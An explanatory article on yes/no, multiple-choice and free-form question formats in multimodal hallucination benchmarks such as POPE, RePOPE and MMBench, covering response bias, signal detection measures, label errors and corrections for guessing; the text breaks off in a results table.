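# Yes/no, multiple-choice and free-form questions in benchmarks of multimodal truthfulness

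## What a truthfulness benchmark asks of a model that reads images

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, sound or video as input alongside text. Given a photo, it can write a caption, answer a question about the scene or read out a sign in the background. It can also get any of these tasks wrong while writing fluently. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes an empty vase in a photo as filled with flowers. Truthfulness benchmarks measure how often models make such errors. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, so new models can be compared with older ones. Most of the published work concerns still images.

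Researchers call each test question an item, and an item has five parts: an image, a question about it, the permitted answers, a reference answer and a scoring rule. The reference answer is what the benchmark's builders stored as correct, and the scoring rule turns the model's output into a mark. A lot can go wrong with these last two parts. In one of Fang and colleagues' items, the question is how many people are in a picture, and the reference answer is "Two people." One model answered "Two." Another wrote a full sentence about a young girl and a man who looks smaller because he is further away. Both answers are right, but a rule that compares the text letter by letter would mark both wrong.

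### One photo, four questions

Take a photo of a brown dog catching a frisbee. One person stands behind the dog. There is no bench. A benchmark builder could ask about it in four ways:

| Question | Permitted answers | Reference answer | Usual scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a bench?" | Yes or no | No | Match the word |
| "What is the dog catching?" (A) a stick (B) a frisbee (C) a ball (D) a bone | One letter | B | Match the letter |
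| "What is the dog catching?" | Any short answer | A frisbee | Compare with the reference, by text matching or with a second language model |
| "Describe this image in detail." | Any text | A list of what is there: dog, frisbee, person | Check each object in the description against the list |

The wrong options in the second row are distractors. A language model that grades answers, as in the third row, is a judge model.

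Some benchmarks use several of these formats to ask about the same picture. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited photos to remove something a viewer would expect, such as the wheels of a blue skateboard lying on a carpet. The yes/no question for that photo is whether there are four wheels beneath the board. The multiple-choice question is what the wheels are made of, with the options aluminium, rubber, plastic and "There are no wheels". The short-answer question is what is beneath the board, for which the builders had to store several acceptable answers, including "Nothing" and "A slight shadow".

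In other cases the format depends on how answers will be scored. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted every question in *KnowHal* to be open, but they made the relation questions multiple choice because people can word the relation between two objects in many ways. They scored the open questions with lenient text matching when the question was sound and with a judge model when it contained a false premise. An overall KnowHal score therefore averages over three grading procedures.

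### Recognising an answer and producing one

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts the formats by whether the benchmark's builder restricts what the model may answer. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions are discriminative because the model picks from a given set of answers. Short free-form answers and descriptions are generative because the model has to come up with the answer itself.

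A discriminative item can only test a falsehood that its author thought of. If the items for the dog photo ask about a bench and a car, a model that would have added an umbrella to its description can still get full marks. Asking about every object on a long list helps, but even then a model may correctly say an object is absent when asked about it and still include that object when describing the photo.

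A model can correctly say that an object is not in a picture, yet include it when describing the same picture. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a picture of bananas in a shop. Asked directly, the model correctly answered that there was no apple and no orange. Asked to describe the picture, it wrote about apples on the left and oranges in the middle. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. The researchers had it describe 500 photos, then asked it whether each object it had made up was in the image. When it answered "No", they deleted the object from the description. The share of descriptions with at least one false object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of false objects among all those mentioned fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. The second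 pair of figures implies that the model answered "No" for roughly two in five of the objects it had made up. It failed to reject the rest, so the two formats do catch many of the same errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that a long description leaves more room for habits of language (living rooms tend to have clocks), while a question about one object ties the model more closely to the picture. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and the gap may well be a different size in current ones.

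Descriptions have the opposite limitation. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody expects a caption to list everything in the scene. If the model writes "A brown dog leaps for a frisbee," the caption is true but doesn't show whether the model registered the person, or whether it would agree that there is a bench. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a street scene that had no traffic light, and its description didn't mention one. When asked whether there was a traffic light, however, it answered yes and placed a man near it. Checking the description alone would not have revealed this error.

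Short free-form answers fall between the discriminative and generative formats. The model has to produce the word "frisbee" itself, as in a generative task, but the question already specifies the subject and presupposes that the dog is catching something. Whole benchmarks can also be hard to classify. The survey lists HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions built partly on visual illusions, as discriminative, while *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a hybrid.

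Caption checks came first. In 2018 Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which counts the objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks. In one of their cases, a system described a woman with a phone as sitting on a bench that wasn't there. In 2023 *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Li, Du and colleagues, introduced POPE, which instead asks yes/no questions about single objects, partly because caption scores changed with the wording of the request. Benchmarks that mix formats began to appear the same year. Of the 27 benchmarks for image-reading models in the survey's main table, twelve are discriminative, nine generative and six both. Much of that imbalance exists because discriminative benchmarks are easier to mark. Mixing has since become common: ReactBench gives short answers half the weight in its score and splits the other half between yes/no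 and multiple choice, and *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports both POPE and CHAIR results. Reporting both is useful there because two models trained on the same data did about equally well on the yes/no questions, but about 30% of the objects in one model's descriptions were false, compared with 20% for the other.

### Hallucination, factual error, truthfulness

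A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the image contradicts or does not support, such as "There is a bench behind the dog" when the picture shows no bench. A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, whatever the picture shows, such as "Frisbees first went on sale in the 1990s." Truthfulness is broader and covers whether the model's statements fit the facts, including when the question or the image is misleading. For the same picture, "What colour is the bench behind the dog?" tests truthfulness, and the truthful reply is that there is no bench.

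Fang and colleagues built their benchmark, TruthfulVQA, around this last kind of question. It pairs each of 5,000 images, most of them chosen to mislead, with three increasingly deceptive multiple-choice questions. The first is plain, such as how many people are in the image. The second adds a misleading cue. The third builds on opening statements that sound like facts. One such question describes the evolution of horses and their supposed intelligence, then asks whether horses can now play the accordion sitting down. Fang and colleagues use a separate word because most earlier benchmarks looked for fabrication on inputs that weren't meant to mislead, where the cause is a gap in knowledge or a mistake in reasoning. A model could do well on those benchmarks and still be misled by a question designed to fool it.

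That is a fair reason to test both, but the distinction is between kinds of input rather than kinds of error. "The bench is green" is the same false sentence about the dog photo whether the question introduced the bench or the model invented it. *MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty by using truthfulness, meaning agreement with objective facts, as the umbrella term. It places hallucination under truthfulness and separates a model's own deficiencies from mistakes caused by misleading inputs.

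Many authors don't separate the words. *ReFACT* (2025) says that the field uses "hallucination", "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, and according to *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), the existing literature applies "hallucination" to any factually incorrect or nonsensical text. The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues has a category of "factuality hallucination", and KnowHal has "knowledge-level hallucination"; both cover what a stricter writer would call factual errors. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which covers text-only models, is stricter and tests whether the output fits the material that the model had. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place, *HalluLens* counts the answer as wrong but not as a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If a document puts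 the 2024 games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, *HalluLens* counts the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the source.

A description that is true in general can be false of a particular image. One ReactBench picture shows a squirrel edited to have spiky quills, so a model that describes its fur as soft and grey is wrong, even though that description fits ordinary squirrels.

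The definition of hallucination can change how a single sentence is marked. Suppose the model correctly adds to its description of the dog photo that frisbees went on sale in 1957. Under the guidelines of Mickus and colleagues, this counts as a hallucination because nobody could verify it from the image, whereas KnowHal includes questions that ask for this sort of background knowledge. Definitions also differ on hedged statements. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to leave phrases like "it looks like" unmarked. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors, but when they audited papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it that way. ReactBench, by contrast, treats every incorrect response as a hallucinated answer, including a miscount of 18 cranes. Two published "hallucination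 rates" may therefore measure very different things.

### From answers to scores

Suppose a benchmark has six yes/no questions about the dog photo. Three are about things in the photo (dog, frisbee, person) and three are about things that are not (bench, umbrella, car). The model answers yes for the dog, the frisbee, the bench and the umbrella, and no for the person and the car.

"Positive" here means a yes. The dog and the frisbee are true positives (TP), since the model said yes and was right. The bench and the umbrella are false positives (FP), and these are the hallucinations. The person is a false negative (FN), something present that the model denied. The car is a true negative (TN). The standard measures follow from these four counts:

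- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all answers = 3/6 = 50%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 2/4 = 50%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2/3 = 67%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of the things present that the model said were present. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two.

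Precision and recall also work for descriptions. A description that mentions a dog, a frisbee, a bench and an umbrella has the same precision of 50% and the same recall of 67%. Kaul and colleagues use precision to measure hallucination and recall to measure coverage, the share of what is in the image that the description mentions. Both are needed because the description "A dog" has perfect precision but a recall of only one third. Accuracy works much less well. CHAIR uses a list of 80 object types, and the dog photo contains three of them, so an empty description would correctly omit the other 77 and score 96%.

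These numbers need to be compared with the chance level, the score that blind guessing earns. Guessing gets 50% of yes/no questions right when present and absent objects are equally common, as in POPE, and 25% of four-option questions. The chance level for short free-form answers is generally near zero, although "frisbee" is a decent guess when the question is what a dog is catching. Descriptions have no fixed chance level. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score on yes/no questions, but nearly half of the way on four-option questions.

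F1 is harder to interpret because its chance level depends on how one guesses. Coin flips on the six questions give an F1 of about 50%. Answering yes to all six gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. That is ten points higher than the F1 of the model above, even though that model correctly answered that there was no car.

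## Yes/no questions and the tendency to agree

POPE, the best-known yes/no benchmark, uses the simplest question from the dog example, which is whether an object is in the picture. Li and colleagues built it from 500 photos in COCO, a public collection whose annotators marked which of 80 object types each photo contains. They picked photos with more than three marked objects and wrote six questions for each, all in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects the annotators marked, so the reference answer is "Yes", and three are about objects they did not mark, so the reference answer is "No".

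### How POPE picks objects and reads answers

POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- **Random:** any three object types that are missing from the photo.
- **Popular:** the three types that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this photo.
- **Adversarial:** the three missing types that most often appear together with the objects in the photo. For a desk with a mouse and a keyboard, a laptop would be a likely choice.

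Li and colleagues chose these because of the errors models made in captions. Roughly half of the objects made up by four models from 2023 were among the ten most common types in COCO. Models also tended to add objects that often appear alongside those actually in the image.

Each version has 1,500 "no" questions and the same 1,500 "yes" questions, so any drop in accuracy between versions comes from the questions about absent objects. InstructBLIP, the best of the models that Li and colleagues tested, had a recall of 93% to 94% on all three versions, but its accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Those figures imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for 16%, 31% and 45% of the absent objects.

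The method also works on photos without annotations. Li and colleagues used an automatic segmentation tool, which outlines and names the objects in a picture, to make questions from two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. The accuracy of the labels for photos outside COCO therefore depends on the tool. Many papers, such as *Mask What Matters* (2026), now use COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA together, for a total of 27,000 questions.

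POPE scores an answer by searching the text for the word "yes" or "no". This is much easier than finding objects in a caption, but Li and colleagues admit that models sometimes use neither word. A word search would miss a clear answer such as "I can see a bench behind the dog". Zhang (2026) uses a stricter method in *Encoded but Disconnected*, checking only the first token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces.

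POPE's main score is F1. Li and colleagues also report accuracy, precision, recall and the yes-ratio, the share of questions to which the model answers "yes". Since half of the reference answers are "yes", a perfect score requires a yes-ratio of 50%.

### A model that always answers "yes"

On the popular and adversarial versions of POPE, MultiModal-GPT, one of the first models tested, answered "yes" to every question. Its accuracy and precision were 50%, its recall was 100% and its F1 was 66.67%. Its answers therefore gave no evidence that it had learned anything about the photos. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, two better-known models, answered "yes" to at least 95% of questions in every version, and their F1 scores were between 66% and 69%.

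F1 hides this problem because it rewards blind agreement, as it did with the six questions about the dog photo. If a model ignores the image and answers "yes" to a random share q of the questions, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is q, so its F1 is q / (q + 0.5), which rises as the model agrees more often. Answering "yes" a tenth of the time gives an F1 of only 0.17, and always answering "no" gives zero by convention, although accuracy is about 50% in every case.

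The yes-ratio can be used to spot models that answer yes to almost every question or almost none, but not to separate good models from bad ones. If half the correct answers are yes, a perfect model and one that guesses at random will both have a yes-ratio of about 50%.

### Separating sight from willingness

A model can wrongly answer "yes" because it can't tell a photo with a bench from one without, or because it needs very little evidence to agree. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that the object is there, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Questions about present objects give more evidence on average than questions about absent ones, but the two ranges overlap.

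Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the model is cautious about answering "yes", as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, and a negative c means that it agrees readily. Both follow from the hit rate H, which is the recall, and the false-positive rate F, which is the share of absent objects that get a "yes":

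- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The formulas assume that the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread.

Two open models make a good worked case. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, published full answer counts for 17 models, and these are from the random version of POPE with its original labels:

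| | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | PaliGemma-3B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to present objects | 1,439 of 1,500 (95.9%) | 1,160 of 1,500 (77.3%) |
| "Yes" to absent objects | 107 of 1,500 (7.1%) | 11 of 1,500 (0.7%) |
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| F1 | 94.5% | 86.9% |
| Yes-ratio | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.74 + 1.47 = 3.21 | 0.75 + 2.44 = 3.19 |
| Criterion c | −0.14 | +0.85 |

The InternVL model's F1 is nearly eight points higher than PaliGemma-3B's, but the two models have equal sensitivity (d′). PaliGemma-3B is just much more cautious about answering yes. A model with the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint would have an accuracy of about 94%. On the adversarial version, PaliGemma-3B has the higher F1, 84.7% against 83.5%, because a model that agrees readily more often says yes to plausible objects that are absent.

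Signal detection is still rare in this field, but Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used it for a yes/no task in which 18 models saw two wildlife photos side by side and were asked whether both showed the same animal. In the hard pairs, different animals looked alike and photos of the same animal looked different, so a model that went by general appearance would be wrong. Seventeen of the 18 models scored below chance on these pairs. Rayeed and colleagues adjusted the counts slightly before applying the formulas, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. With that adjustment, MultiModal-GPT's answers on POPE give a d′ of zero and a c of about −3.4.

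### Improving the score by moving the threshold

The distinction matters most when somebody claims to have reduced hallucination. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a popular method, runs a model on the original image and a distorted copy, then subtracts the copy's answer scores from the original's. The distorted copy is meant to bring out hallucinations so that the subtraction can remove them. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found a simpler effect on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered "no" to the distorted images, so subtracting those scores pushed its final answers towards "yes".

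Raising the share of "yes" answers can help or hurt accuracy, depending on how often the model already answered "yes". On the random COCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA questions, the share was already 54.0%. VCD raised it to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

On a balanced test, accuracy and yes-ratio determine H and F, so the sensitivity, d′, can be calculated from these scores. On the COCO questions, d′ fell from about 2.75 to about 2.45 while accuracy rose. If the equal-spread assumption is roughly right, VCD made the model slightly worse at telling present objects from absent ones but improved its accuracy by moving the threshold closer to the middle.

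Yin and colleagues then deliberately tested two changes that could not improve the model's visual perception. One added the words "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" were close. Both gave gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

They also found a problem with the baselines in many papers, which let the model pick its answer at random according to its probabilities. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "No" a probability of 91.2% for a mobile phone that wasn't there, so random picking would produce a wrong "Yes" in 8.8% of attempts. Contrastive methods usually include a filter that discards unlikely words, which in this example leaves "No" as the only option. The filter accounted for nearly all of the gain in such comparisons, and taking the most probable answer would have had the same effect.

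This is strong evidence that gains on POPE don't prove better visual perception. Contrastive decoding may still help with descriptions, which POPE doesn't test. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) follows up by tracking the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" across layers. This gap is close to what signal detection theory calls "evidence", and researchers can read it directly in any open model. They could therefore adjust the threshold for answering "Yes" and compare models at the same criterion.

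### Which way models lean

The tendency to answer "yes" seen in 2023 is not universal. Twelve of Neuhaus and Hein's 17 models answered "yes" to fewer than half of the POPE questions. Zhang examined 200 errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made on the adversarial version, and 158 were wrong "no" answers. Adding an instruction to say yes when in doubt corrected 31 of the 158, but Zhang notes that giving one such instruction for the whole benchmark doesn't raise overall accuracy.

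The questions matter as well as the model. *VaPR* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on a different benchmark, NaturalBench, even where the right answer was "no". Text-only models are no more consistent. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), turning a neutral two-option question into a yes/no question made English answers equivalent to "no" more common in all five models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings in both directions, depending on the model. A benchmark therefore can't correct for response bias by assuming that models like to agree. It has to measure the bias for each model. (Rewording or negating the question can move POPE scores too.)

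### Why balanced questions hide false positives

POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, but a typical photo lacks far more object types than it contains. Precision depends heavily on that mix. Take a model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and suppose that the photo contains three of the 80 COCO types:

| | Three present, three absent | All 80 types |
|---|---|---|
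| Correct "yes" answers | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| False "yes" answers | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.1 × 77 = 7.7 |
| Precision | 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.90 | 2.7 / 10.4 = 0.26 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both columns describe the same model with the same error rates, but when the test covers all 80 types, about three in four of its "yes" answers are false. To keep a precision of 0.90 on that test, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4%.

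Kaul and colleagues ran this complete test. They point out that even the three versions of POPE together ask about at most 12 of the 80 types per photo. Their version, POPE-C, asks about every type for every photo in the COCO validation set, and the results for two LLaVA models were much worse:

| Model | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.3 | POPE | 58.0 | 98.4 | 73.0 |
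| LLaVA-v1.3 | POPE-C | 7.7 | 99.2 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | POPE | 81.9 | 90.8 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | POPE-C | 58.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 |

If about three types of object are present in each photo, a precision of 7.7% means LLaVA-v1.3 wrongly answered yes for around 36 absent types per photo, nearly half of the absent types. The same calculation gives fewer than two for LLaVA-v1.5. The two models' F1 scores on POPE were only 13 points apart, which badly understates that difference. Both models date from 2023, so the figures show what balanced sampling can hide but are weak evidence of how often current models hallucinate.

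Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. It does undercount false answers, but their figures also imply that the rate of false answers per question is lower in POPE-C. LLaVA-v1.5 wrongly said yes to about 20% of the absent objects in POPE but only about 2% of those in POPE-C, because most of the added objects are unlikely to appear in the scene and so are easy to reject. Precision still fell because POPE-C asks about many more absent objects.

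The complete test isn't natural either, because users rarely ask 80 questions about a photo. Always answering "no" would also score 96% on the dog photo, as would an empty description. Rayeed and colleagues, who had 312 possible attributes per bird photo, avoided yes/no questions for this reason and asked for the wing colour instead of asking about each colour in turn. For POPE, the simplest remedy is to publish H and F separately, so that anyone can calculate the precision for whatever mix of questions they care about.

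### Wrong labels in POPE

All of these scores depend on the reference answers being right. Neuhaus and Hein checked those answers by relabelling the 500 COCO photos. Two people had to agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" (average of the three versions) | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

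Most of the labeling errors are in questions whose answer was marked "yes". The original annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli and a kite over somebody's shoulder as an umbrella. In questions marked "no", they had missed things that were hard to see, such as people behind glass. The ambiguous cases are questions of definition, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

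Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and called the result RePOPE. On the random version, the number of false positives nearly doubled for most models, because models had been getting credit for "seeing" objects that weren't there. Rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, but the F1 ranking of the 17 models, averaged over the three versions, changed a great deal:

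| Model | F1 rank on POPE | F1 rank on RePOPE | Yes-ratio on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 41.2% |

The models that fell had answered "yes" more often than the more cautious models that rose. This makes sense if nearly a tenth of the "yes" labels are wrong, since a cautious model loses marks for correctly answering "no" when a kite is labeled as an umbrella.

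The label errors also limit what a truthful model can score on the original POPE. Its recall can't be higher than 90.7%, because the other 9.3% of the "yes" questions are about objects that aren't there. Five of the 17 models exceeded that limit, so some of their answers that were marked correct must have been false. A model that answered every clear question correctly and matched the label on half of the ambiguous ones would have an accuracy of about 90% and an F1 of about 89%. The best F1 in Neuhaus and Hein's test was 90.1%, so the original labels leave no room at the top of the ranking for a more truthful model to stand out.

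The same imaginary model would have a yes-ratio of about 44%, so part of the apparent lean towards "no" in recent models comes from correctly answering "no" where the label is wrongly "yes". Signal detection removes the effect of the threshold but doesn't correct label errors, so the tie in the worked case above also disappears once the labels are corrected. On the random version, d′ is then about 4.1 for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and 3.2 for PaliGemma-3B, though the higher value is uncertain because that model missed only two of 1,159 present objects.

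### Credit only when both answers are right

Another way to deal with response bias is to group questions that have different right answers and give credit only if the model gets all of them right. MME, a broad benchmark from 2023, has two questions per image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". *Mask What Matters* describes MME's score as the sum of ordinary accuracy and a stricter "accuracy+", which requires both answers on an image to be right.

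*NaturalBench* (2024) uses groups of two similar photos and two questions, and the right answer to each question changes from one photo to the other. A model can earn credit for correctly answering one question on both photos, both questions on one photo, or both questions on both photos.

If a model ignores the images and answers "yes" with probability q, it gets a linked pair right with probability q × (1 − q). That is never more than 25%:

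| Scoring rule | Coin flips | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 50% | 50% |
| Two linked questions, both right | 25% | 0% |
| NaturalBench group, all four right | 6.25% | 0% |

On each MME task, where the combined score goes up to 200, coin flips earn 75 and constant agreement earns 50.

Pairing two photos also stops models from guessing based on the question alone. In MME, the answer to whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and for furniture it is always "no". In the NaturalBench paper, a GPT-3.5 trained on the questions and answers of older benchmarks, without any images, scored far above chance on them and sometimes matched a LLaVA-1.5 trained with the images. On NaturalBench it couldn't beat chance. MME's rule doesn't prevent this kind of guessing, because both of its questions are about the same image and a model that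 knows the usual answers can get both right.

The habit is strong in older models. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) asked three LLaVA models the NaturalBench questions without the photos and found that the models mostly gave a default "yes" or "no". When the photo contradicted that default, their accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower.

Newer models still score much lower when a pair counts only if both answers are right. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on MMVP, which has 300 two-option questions in 150 pairs. Each pair asks the same question about two similar photos, and the correct answers are opposite. The model got 80.0% of the questions right but only 63.3% of the pairs, which works out to 95 pairs with both answers right, 50 with one right and 5 with none. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same option for both photos, so in a third of the pairs the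 difference between the photos didn't change the model's answer.

HallusionBench, which is built partly on visual illusions, has three scores, which *TGIF* (2026) lists as accuracy over all questions, over question pairs and over figures. A figure counts as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. In Cui and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B scored almost the same on single questions, at 71.6% and 71.0%, but 54.9% and 45.4% on whole figures. The chance level for figures depends on how many questions each one has, since every extra yes/no question halves the chance of guessing them all correctly.

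Paired scores are better as a headline number, but a model's threshold for answering "yes" still affects them. If errors are independent, a model gets a yes/no pair right with probability H × (1 − F). On POPE's original random labels, that would be 89% for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and 77% for PaliGemma-3B, even though the two models had the same sensitivity. Unlike F1, pairing penalises equal leans towards "yes" and "no" by the same amount.

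### POPE scores in 2026

Researchers still report POPE, mostly to compare methods for reducing hallucination. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a new method with ten earlier ones. *Beyond Logits* (2026) also uses POPE, with questions from all three image collections. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure has become standard, so researchers usually report POPE and CHAIR together. POPE also takes little compute because it needs no judge model, and researchers need a POPE score to put a new method in the same table as older ones.

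Many of the models in these tables are old. Hu and colleagues' main comparison uses LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, and their newest models are two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL from 2025. Baselines don't always match across papers. Hu and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5 at 83.5% accuracy on the random version before any fix, while Yin and colleagues measured 87.1%. That gap is larger than the gain Yin and colleagues recorded for VCD.

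A single POPE score is of little use on its own, as the Qwen2.5-VL results show. The 7B model had the higher accuracy (86.1% against 85.5%), but the 3B model had the higher F1 (86.9% against 84.7%). These scores imply that the 7B model answered "yes" to roughly 41% of the questions and the 3B model to roughly 61%. Both have a d′ of about 2.4.

Some researchers have started to change their practice. *Mask What Matters* uses the RePOPE labels for the COCO questions, and Cui and colleagues leave out POPE and report paired scores. Neuhaus and Hein warn that better labels don't make the questions harder, and many models already answer more than 90% of the questions correctly for both present and absent objects. They recommend adding DASH-B, a benchmark with a similar design but more difficult absent objects.

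## Multiple-choice questions and what the options give away

Multiple-choice questions require a model to pick one answer from several, so it can't pass by agreeing with everything, and blind guesses are right less often than on yes/no questions. But the options also show the model the right answer alongside invented wrong ones. Both the right and wrong answers can help it in ways unrelated to the picture.

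### Writing the distractors

A distractor has to be false for the picture yet believable to somebody who can't see it. For the frisbee question about the dog photo, "a toy" would be a bad distractor because it is also true, and so would "a piano", because nobody would choose it.

Benchmark builders either write the wrong options by hand or have a language model write them. For *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) had student volunteers collect 3,217 questions with two to four options each. More than 80% of the questions came from the internet, and the volunteers wrote the rest for images from public datasets.

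*LongHalQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) based many of its wrong options on mistakes a model had made while describing images. GPT-4V, an early image-reading model from OpenAI, described 500 busy scenes, and 78.8% of the descriptions contained at least one hallucination. GPT-4V then checked each sentence twice, an object detector supplied further evidence, and people corrected the analysis. Finally, GPT-4V rewrote the faulty descriptions so that each contained exactly one error, and added an error to those that had none.

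### Reading a letter off the output

Exact matching is the strictest way to score an answer. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, accepted "A" but not "A." or "A)". This penalises models that pick the right option but write it differently, which was common in 2023.

MMBench therefore has two steps. A program searches the output for a letter, and if that fails, GPT-4 reads the question, the options and the output and returns the letter of the closest option, or "Z" if none fits. The letter search worked on only 77.4% of the answers from Qwen-VL-Plus, a commercial model. With that search alone, Qwen-VL-Plus had an accuracy of 64.5%, below the 70.9% of MiniCPM-V, a small open model. Their order reversed with GPT-4 as the parser, with Qwen-VL-Plus at 79.5% and MiniCPM-V at 75.4%. GPT-4 chose the same letter as human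 readers in 91.5% of about 420 hard cases.

Another method ignores the written output and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its next token. This always produces an answer, even if the model would have written something else. A variant compares the probabilities of the option texts instead of the letters, averaged per token so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. The choice of method can affect the score more than the choice of model. On A-OKVQA questions, Rosenthal and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 12.3% with exact matching in the dataset's standard layout and 68.2% when they compared option texts.

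### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With n options, its accuracy A is

A = k + (1 − k) / n

and solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (nA − 1) / (n − 1)

If a model's guesses are random and its other answers are all correct, an accuracy of 70% means that it answered 60% of the questions without guessing if there were four options, but only 40% if there were two.

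The formula assumes that a model which doesn't know the answer finds all the options equally plausible. With weak distractors, it can rule some out first. Here is what happens to a model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test:

| Distractors it rules out before guessing | Accuracy | Share known, according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 40% |
| One | 60% | 47% |
| Two | 70% | 60% |

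The test in the last row lists four options, but the model can easily dismiss two of them, so the formula overstates the model's knowledge by half. Adding more options doesn't fix this if the extra ones are also easy to dismiss.

Ruling out options can reflect partial knowledge of the image. A model that can make out something round in the dog's mouth can discard the stick and the bone, then guess between the frisbee and the ball. The formula doesn't account for this partial knowledge. It also fails if a model picks an attractive distractor more often than chance. A can then fall below 1/n, making k negative, which is a sign that the model is being misled rather than guessing.

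### Rotating the options

Models may pick one position or letter more often than the others, regardless of the options' content. This position bias is the multiple-choice counterpart of a tendency to answer "yes". A model that picks A too often scores higher on a test where A is often right. MMBench addresses this with circular scoring, which presents each question as many times as it has options and shifts the options by one place each time. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time.

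In Liu, Duan and colleagues' example, the question is how many apples are in an image that contains four. The options start in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, so the right letter is A. In the next three rounds it is D, C and then B. The model answers correctly in every round except the third, where it picks B instead of C, so it fails the question. Evaluators can stop at the first mistake, so the procedure takes less than four times as much computation as asking once.

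| Model | One fixed order | Right in every rotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% |
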